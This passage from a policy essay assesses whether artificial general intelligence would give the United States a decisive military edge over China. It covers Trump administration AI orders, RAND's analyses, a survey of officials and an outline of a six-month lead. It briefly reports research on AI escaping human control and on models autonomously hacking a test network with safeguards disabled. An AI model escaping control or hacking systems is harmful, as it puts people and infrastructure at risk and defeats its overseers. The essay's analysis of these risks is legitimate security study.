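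Trump rescinded the memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, criticized the change. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change more neutrally, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

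These disputes are about how the government uses its own AI. A less well-known loss matters more for the secretary's question, because NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the assessment Biden ordered of the American AI industry's competitive advantage over other countries. He had told the director of the National Economic Council to coordinate that assessment, which was to cover chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power, and to identify what might threaten the American position.

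That study concerned companies rather than armed forces, and it was due in April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so it would not have answered the question either. But it required a comparison of the two sides, a step that is usually left out. An assessor could have started from it to judge whether an American lead in AI would last.

### A secret benchmark for hacking

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government examine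 such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so its director can readily report findings to Hegseth. The director could also learn about American models before release, which the testing team under section 1533 cannot do.

The scheme depends on companies' cooperation, as Trump ruled out any compulsory license or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing budgets. But the administration has not always left matters to the companies. According to the same report, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

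The benchmark could be useful for a net assessment because the NSA could run the same tests on American models and at least the Chinese models that are public. The order does not limit the measurements to American models, and Chinese companies publish many of theirs for anyone to download.

A pair of scores would still leave much to work out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the best American model breaks into 90 percent of the test networks and the best Chinese one into 70 percent. The American advantage would mean little if Chinese armed forces kept their most important systems off the internet, and the Chinese model could be the more dangerous one if American bases patched their software slowly. An assessor would also have to ask how long each side could keep using a way in before the other noticed and closed it. AGI might matter most in fields that the benchmark leaves out, such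 as weapons design or campaign planning.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and firms that run critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

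That list suggests a body concerned mainly with domestic policy. Its defense role depends on its members, including Clayton and Michael. Clayton is responsible for the estimates of foreign AI that NSPM-11 requires, and Michael knows the Pentagon's own programs. Together they could get most of the material for a net assessment and ask their staffs to put it together, and they would have direct access to the president.

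But nobody has publicly asked the Force to study a military question. Its members are senior officials with other jobs, so they are as short of time as the AI Futures Steering Committee, without the deadline that Congress set for the committee's report. The Force works for the president, so the secretary of defense would not necessarily be the first to see anything it wrote.

### One name for every kind of AI

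The Force, like the renamed CDAO, takes its name from Trump's order of September 29. "Super Intelligence", or SI, went from an idea to official policy in about a week. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump proposed the name in a speech at the United Nations and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. About 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), cites no other consultation.

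Agencies must use the new term, Super Intelligence, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Laws keep the old one, and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The order borrows the legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals that people set, so a program that forecasts when a truck will need new brakes counts as Super Intelligence under the order. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until November 28 to draft a proper definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in law.

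The White House argued that the old name understated what the technology can do, because today's best systems do far more than imitate human thinking. That is a fair description of the leading models, but the new name fits less well for everything the law counts as AI.

Researchers still need "superintelligence", normally one word, in its older sense of an intellect beyond the human level. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it's hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. A reader who had just seen the phrase on a government website about chatbots could easily misunderstand him.

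Even inside the government, the use of "SI" and "AI" is mixed. Giella found that the State Department calls one of its projects its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about SI have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to use "SI" only for models that are at or near real superintelligence. If he's right, Congress and the Pentagon will use the term to mean different things.

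This makes the public record harder to study. Anyone counting mentions of superintelligence in Pentagon documents, to see when officials began to take the idea seriously, would find a sudden jump in the autumn of 2026 caused only by the order. Searching for the one-word spelling helps a little, but journalists use both spellings for Trump's term. It is safer to check a document's date and whether it describes a system that exists.

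The steering committee's report on AGI, due in January, will be an early test of the official vocabulary, which now treats AGI as one type of Super Intelligence. In ordinary usage, superintelligence is what might come after AGI. Congress told the committee to look at AI more advanced than any that exists, but the committee will need another name for systems beyond human level if it wants to discuss them.

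Foreign analysts may have the most trouble with the phrase. The usual Chinese word for superintelligence is a literal translation of "super intelligence", so a Chinese officer who read in translation that the Pentagon would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure military superiority could think it was claiming to have AI beyond human level. ONA's staff learned a great deal from Soviet military journals, and the Chinese armed forces presumably read American statements with the same care. Most Chinese analysts would probably work out what the phrase means, but a misreading during a crisis could be dangerous.

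### Britain's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge

The British Ministry of Defence has the nearest foreign counterpart to ONA, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the minister in charge of defence. "Challenge" refers to testing the ministry's own plans and assumptions. The ministry took this more seriously after the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticized how little anyone had questioned the case for invading. The office was meant to use war games, "red teams" that argue the enemy's side, and outside academics. Its first director, the Oxford historian Rob Johnson, started in 2022.

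This arrangement has an advantage over Marshall's. ONA's analysts often had to criticize American plans, but the directives governing the office required them only to compare the two sides. An office with "challenge" in its name has permission to tell a minister that his AI strategy rests on an unproven premise.

Johnson left in 2024 and soon afterwards told the Financial Times that British forces were not ready for a conflict of any scale. Such an office exists to make blunt judgments like this, but the public heard this one only after he had left. The ministry began a large reorganization in 2025, and the office's present standing is unclear. It does not appear to have published anything on AGI, but it writes mainly for the minister and may have studied the subject without publishing its work.

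A British assessment of AGI would also start from a different position, because Britain is unlikely to build AGI before the United States or China does. Its analysts would have to ask how far the country could rely on an American system and what a Chinese one could do to it. Their findings on the Chinese system could be useful in Washington. In NSPM-11 Trump told the secretary of state to plan how to share American findings about foreign AI with allies, and the United States could reasonably ask for a British assessment in return.

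## Would AGI be decisive? What published analyses argue

No Pentagon office has published a judgment on whether AGI would be strategically decisive. Several researchers outside government have studied this question or a similar one, and their work gives a fair idea of what an official answer would have to cover. Most think AGI could matter a great deal in war, but they disagree about whether the first country to have it could gain an advantage that rivals could neither copy nor withstand.

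### RAND's five problems

On March 25, 2025, twelve days after Hegseth ordered ONA closed, Jim Mitre of RAND testified about AGI to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for an AGI steering committee four months later. Mitre's testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), condensed a paper he had written that February with his colleague Joel Predd.

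Two of the five problems bear directly on the secretary's question. One is the "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that AGI suddenly gives to one country. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to hit back in cyberspace. In Cold War nuclear planning, a "splendid" first strike was one that destroyed the enemy's weapons before he could fire them.

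The other is a "systemic shift" in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI. Finding forces might become easier than hiding them, or large numbers of cheap weapons might start to beat a few precise ones. Countries that adapted well would gain influence. Citing Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Mitre told the senators that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

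The secretary would need early warning and networks that are hard to break into if the threat were a wonder weapon, but armed forces that learn faster than the rival's if it were a systemic shift.

The other problems Mitre lists are that AGI could teach people without expertise to build dangerous weapons, that it could escape human control and act on its own, and that the race for it could cause a war. He later warned that easing one problem may worsen another, according to a summary of the same title by the research firm NSI (2025). For example, a crash program to get a wonder weapon first might frighten a rival into acting early.

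Mitre did not say how likely any of this was or when it might happen. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he said the government should look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and prepare for contingencies such as China getting ahead. He also suggested that the Pentagon use the five problems to check its next defense strategy. They work well for that, but they mostly list the topics a net assessment would cover.

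RAND's next major report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), explores eight possible futures. A summary reprinted by the Romanian website geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three. In "The New '90s", a centralized effort to develop AGI strengthens the United States while others trail. In "Cold War 2", development is spread more widely, which helps American rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

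Comparing the first two is useful because it isolates a factor governments can influence, the number of organizations building AGI. But scenarios only show what might follow from a given starting point. A defense secretary would still need someone to judge which scenario he was in and what the American and Chinese armed forces could do to each other in it.

### How a lead might become decisive

The argument that AGI would be decisive has four steps. AI takes over AI research, and the country where this happens first pulls further ahead. Its AI systems then produce a weapon or technique that rivals cannot offset, and the country uses it, or threatens to, before they catch up.

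All four steps have to hold for the argument to be right. If each step had a 50 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 6 percent chance of being right. At 80 percent per step, it would have about a 41 percent chance. These odds are invented to illustrate how moderate disagreements about each step can produce very different conclusions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility seriously enough to propose a strategy around it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Eric Schmidt is the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The paper is about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. AGI matters to its argument mainly as the stage before superintelligence, when AI becomes able to do the research that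 leads to it.

There is now some evidence for the first step. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, the independent AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. That same month, Croxton (2026) reported to a defense audience in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. The worry in his article is a runaway loop, in which better AI speeds up research that produces still better AI.

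METR had access to internal data, which makes this stronger evidence than a company's own statement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. The finding also covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), although its chief has since called AI's contribution to AI development a major factor in recent gains. METR's estimate shows that AI has probably begun to speed up AI development, which might produce military power, but it does not show that a faster laboratory does so.

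The second step depends on who else speeds up. The American lead grows every month if automated research stays in American laboratories, but it need not grow at all if Chinese laboratories automate at about the same time, since both sides then move faster. Computing power favors the Americans because running thousands of AI researchers takes many chips.

The best evidence on the third step is about hacking. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks, and this one was a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol,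 had never succeeded.

This shows that skilled hacking has become cheap and that the ability can improve sharply from one model to the next, so a rival could have little warning. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas a military command would be watching its networks.

A splendid first cyber strike would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose an enemy could retaliate from any of 200 networks, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each one. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 200 would be about 13 percent. But the attempts might not be independent, because one flaw in widely used software could open many networks together, and a very capable model would be good at finding such flaws.

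Attacks outside the laboratory look less dramatic so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that criminals and others using AI agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent but were not doing anything new, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But many of those attackers used cheap open models, so their results are a poor guide to what a government with the best model could do.

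In the last step, Hendrycks and colleagues make their own proposal. They expect that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Because sabotage is relatively easy, they argue, this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

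If they are right, a lead in AI would rarely become decisive, because rivals could stop the leader in time. But sabotage would work only if the rivals noticed the project, believed it would succeed and struck before it did. A loop that squeezed years of research into a few months would leave them little time to do so. Chinese leaders might also not dare to attack a data center in the United States, a nuclear power, based only on an uncertain intelligence report. The threat of sabotage may restrain a visible project more than a hidden one.

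### Why a lead might not settle much

Many of the objections concern what happens after the research succeeds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable AI becomes.

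They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. This distinction matters for military uses. A model can practice hacking millions of times and learn from each attempt, because it is clear whether it got into the network. Nobody can test a plan for defending Taiwan that way without a war. The impressive results on cyber ranges may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI would run a campaign.

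The three write about society in general, but armed forces can change much faster once a war begins. Both armies in Ukraine did so when they adopted drones, though neither gained a lasting advantage from it.

OpenAI argues in a document on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. As an AI company, it has an interest in presenting its product as the next such technology. But if AGI does resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, it would shift power gradually, and a short lead would matter less than people who expect AGI to be decisive assume.

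Another reason to doubt that AGI would be decisive is that rivals might copy it. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former Pentagon official said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched what American models could do only months earlier, at a tenth of the cost. He meant this as a warning about China, but it also suggests that an American lead would be hard to keep. This may not hold for AGI, because Chinese developers have been able to study models that American companies sell to the public. If a company kept its AGI private, rivals would find it harder to copy, although spies could still steal it.

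The possibility of nuclear retaliation is probably the strongest objection to the idea that AGI would bring a quick, decisive victory. An enemy whose power grid and command networks had been disabled would still have its submarines at sea, and one Chinese Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles. A leader who expected to lose everything might use them. To prevent this, the country with AGI would have to find and destroy nearly all the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they launched. AI might help with both by combining data from many sensors, but the attacker would need great confidence in a system that nobody could fully test beforehand.

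Some people who work closest to nuclear weapons are less reassured. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that the current American defense program predates capable machine intelligence and cannot by itself protect the country from AI-enabled threats. They want entirely new elements added, starting with steps that involve their own parent department, the Department of Energy. They address whether the present forces are enough, not whether AGI would overcome deterrence.

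Nuclear deterrence also leaves many of a country's interests unprotected. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan despite having nuclear weapons. AGI could therefore decide a limited war, perhaps over Taiwan, while U.S. and Chinese nuclear forces continued to deter attacks on either homeland.

Finally, industry and logistics would constrain AGI's military effects. An American attack submarine takes six years or more to build, so even a perfect new design would arrive long after rivals had built their own AGI. In the meantime, fuel, ammunition, ports and trained crews would limit what a brilliant plan could achieve. Most of these limits don't apply to software, which may be why so many accounts of decisive AI involve cyberattacks. Cheap drones are less constrained than submarines but more constrained than software.

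RAND's more recent work reflects these doubts. RAND (2026) describes AI competition as a pentathlon of five related races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt AI across the economy. A country could win the race to AGI but lose the one for military power. RAND also subtracts the harm from accidents and misuse when it counts AI's benefits, so a country that wins hastily could gain less than it expected.

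The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a notice of a report that Zachary Burdette helped write at RAND, advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, decentralized command and resistance to cyberattack. Much of this advice would make sense for a country trying both to exploit its own AI and to survive a rival's.

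Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further in that direction. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This strategy would suit a secretary who never got a clear answer on whether AGI would be decisive, but how much to spend on it would still depend partly on how dangerous he thinks a rival's AGI would be.

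### What current and former officials expect

Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people who have worked on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 respondents. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, and 47 percent of that group, or about 45 people, had served in the Defense Department.

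The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The survey defined AGI strictly, as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents typically expected superintelligence five years after AGI, though 20 thought superintelligence would never arrive. That is much slower than the loop in the argument for decisiveness, which might take only months.

On whether reliable warning signs would appear before AGI, 39 percent of respondents were confident, another 5 percent were very confident, and 39 percent were skeptical. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone relying on sabotage, which depends on noticing a rival's project. Fifty-four percent expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and only 7 percent expected it to become less likely. Asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32 percent were unsure and 23 percent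 expected new conflict between great powers.

None of the 58 findings in the report concerns whether AGI would be decisive. The closest is that some respondents, when asked about escalation, wrote that the effect would depend on which country held the advantage. Respondents were more worried that AI would speed up military decisions beyond commanders' control, which 62 percent ranked among their top three military risks.

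In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who criticized the CDAO's demotion, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, cite Andrew Marshall. They write that he thought misjudging your own institution's ability to adapt was a worse mistake than misjudging an enemy's capability. One respondent complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

The survey cannot show what officials in general believe. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and referrals, and about a third completed the survey. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so people who think AI is overrated may be missing. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, supported the project. Some results rest on far fewer than 111 answers. The news report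 *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) took its headline from the question about losing control of AI, on which the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

Foreign policy experts are no closer to agreement. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, asked 350 of them what AI and its governance would look like in 2035, they disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up. Both surveys closed before METR and the UK AI Security Institute published their autumn findings, which might have changed some answers.

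### A six-month lead over China, in outline

Suppose an American laboratory builds AGI six months before any Chinese one, and the secretary wants to know what the lead would be worth in a confrontation over Taiwan. Six months is the low end of the range that Slotkin and Michael gave for the American lead in May 2026. The outline roughly follows the order that ONA's analysts used.

The United States wants Taiwan's position to stay roughly as it is, while China wants control of the island. An American president would be unlikely to attack China merely because its AI was six months behind, which limits what he could do with a temporary lead. He could use the time to close gaps in the networks of American bases, plan better and design decoys. A Chinese lead of the same length might be worth more because China wants to change the status quo, though it would still have to move an army across about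 100 miles of water.

**The comparison.** In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to CFR. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of the top ones. Fielding time matters too, as it does in the case for rapid adoption. In its simplest form:

American military lead = lead in building AGI + Chinese fielding time − American fielding time

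With a six-month lead in building AGI, invented fielding times give very different results.

| American fielding time | Chinese fielding time | Who fields AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | United States, by 15 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | United States, by 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | Both at the same time |
| 18 months | 6 months | China, by 6 months |

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side uses its models better, and that China can immediately put its technology companies to work for its military. CNAS (2026) found that the Chinese military had been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. Neither estimates how long China would take to field a new model, which is what an assessor would need most. That time would also depend on the use. A staff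 officer can start using a chatbot in a day, while linking AGI to sensors and missiles could take many months.

Public measures of the American lead over China in AI conflict. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite it, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. But Michael thought the American lead had grown. Both could be right, because scores converge as models near the top of a test, even if one model is still pulling ahead on harder work.

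The possible speed-up from automated research matters more. Progress can be measured in months of work at the old pace. If American laboratories start six months ahead and double their pace for a year while Chinese laboratories do not, the Americans add 24 months of progress and the Chinese add 12, so the lead grows from 6 months to 18. If both double their pace, the lead stays at six months of work, but Chinese laboratories can do that work in three months. An assessor would therefore need to know whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic was spreading, and to whom.

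The United States and China have different military advantages. Taiwan is next to China and about 5,000 miles from Hawaii. China produces close to 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods, well ahead of the United States, so it could probably build drones from a new design faster. American forces have used AI in a real war, against Iran, while China has not fought a war since 1979. Beijing may be making up for this with Russian help. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a press investigation that found a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Beijing can also order its companies to cooperate, while American companies can refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did.

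**The indicators.** JPMorganChase, whose research center has published its own framework for tracking the competition, recommends leading indicators over snapshots of current capability. For the war that concerns the secretary, useful ones might include:

- how many advanced chips China obtains, and whether power use or cooling gives away a hidden data center, which Senator Banks also asked about
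- how long Chinese military units take to start exercising with a newly released model
- what the Chinese military tries to buy, since its procurement documents already show a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites
- how quickly American bases fix the flaws that AI finds in their software
- whether China sends more nuclear submarines to sea or disperses its missiles, which could mean that its leaders fear the American lead

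Better intelligence could improve every figure given so far, but it could not settle what AGI would add to a battle that nobody has fought, or how Chinese leaders would react to being behind. They might wait six months, or they might decide that the gap would only grow and move against Taiwan or an American data center while they still could. Mitre warned that what nations believe about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology. An expert on the Chinese leadership and an expert on the models might reasonably reach different conclusions, and no further measurement would show which was right.

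On the public evidence, a six-month U.S. lead would probably not be decisive. Fielding new systems could plausibly take longer than that, China could copy or steal the technology, and its nuclear forces would survive a cyberattack. This judgment would change if the United States alone had the research speed-up for a year or more and the systems it produced could also find submarines or reliably disable an enemy's command networks. As far as the public record shows, neither condition holds today, but the first could arise without much warning.
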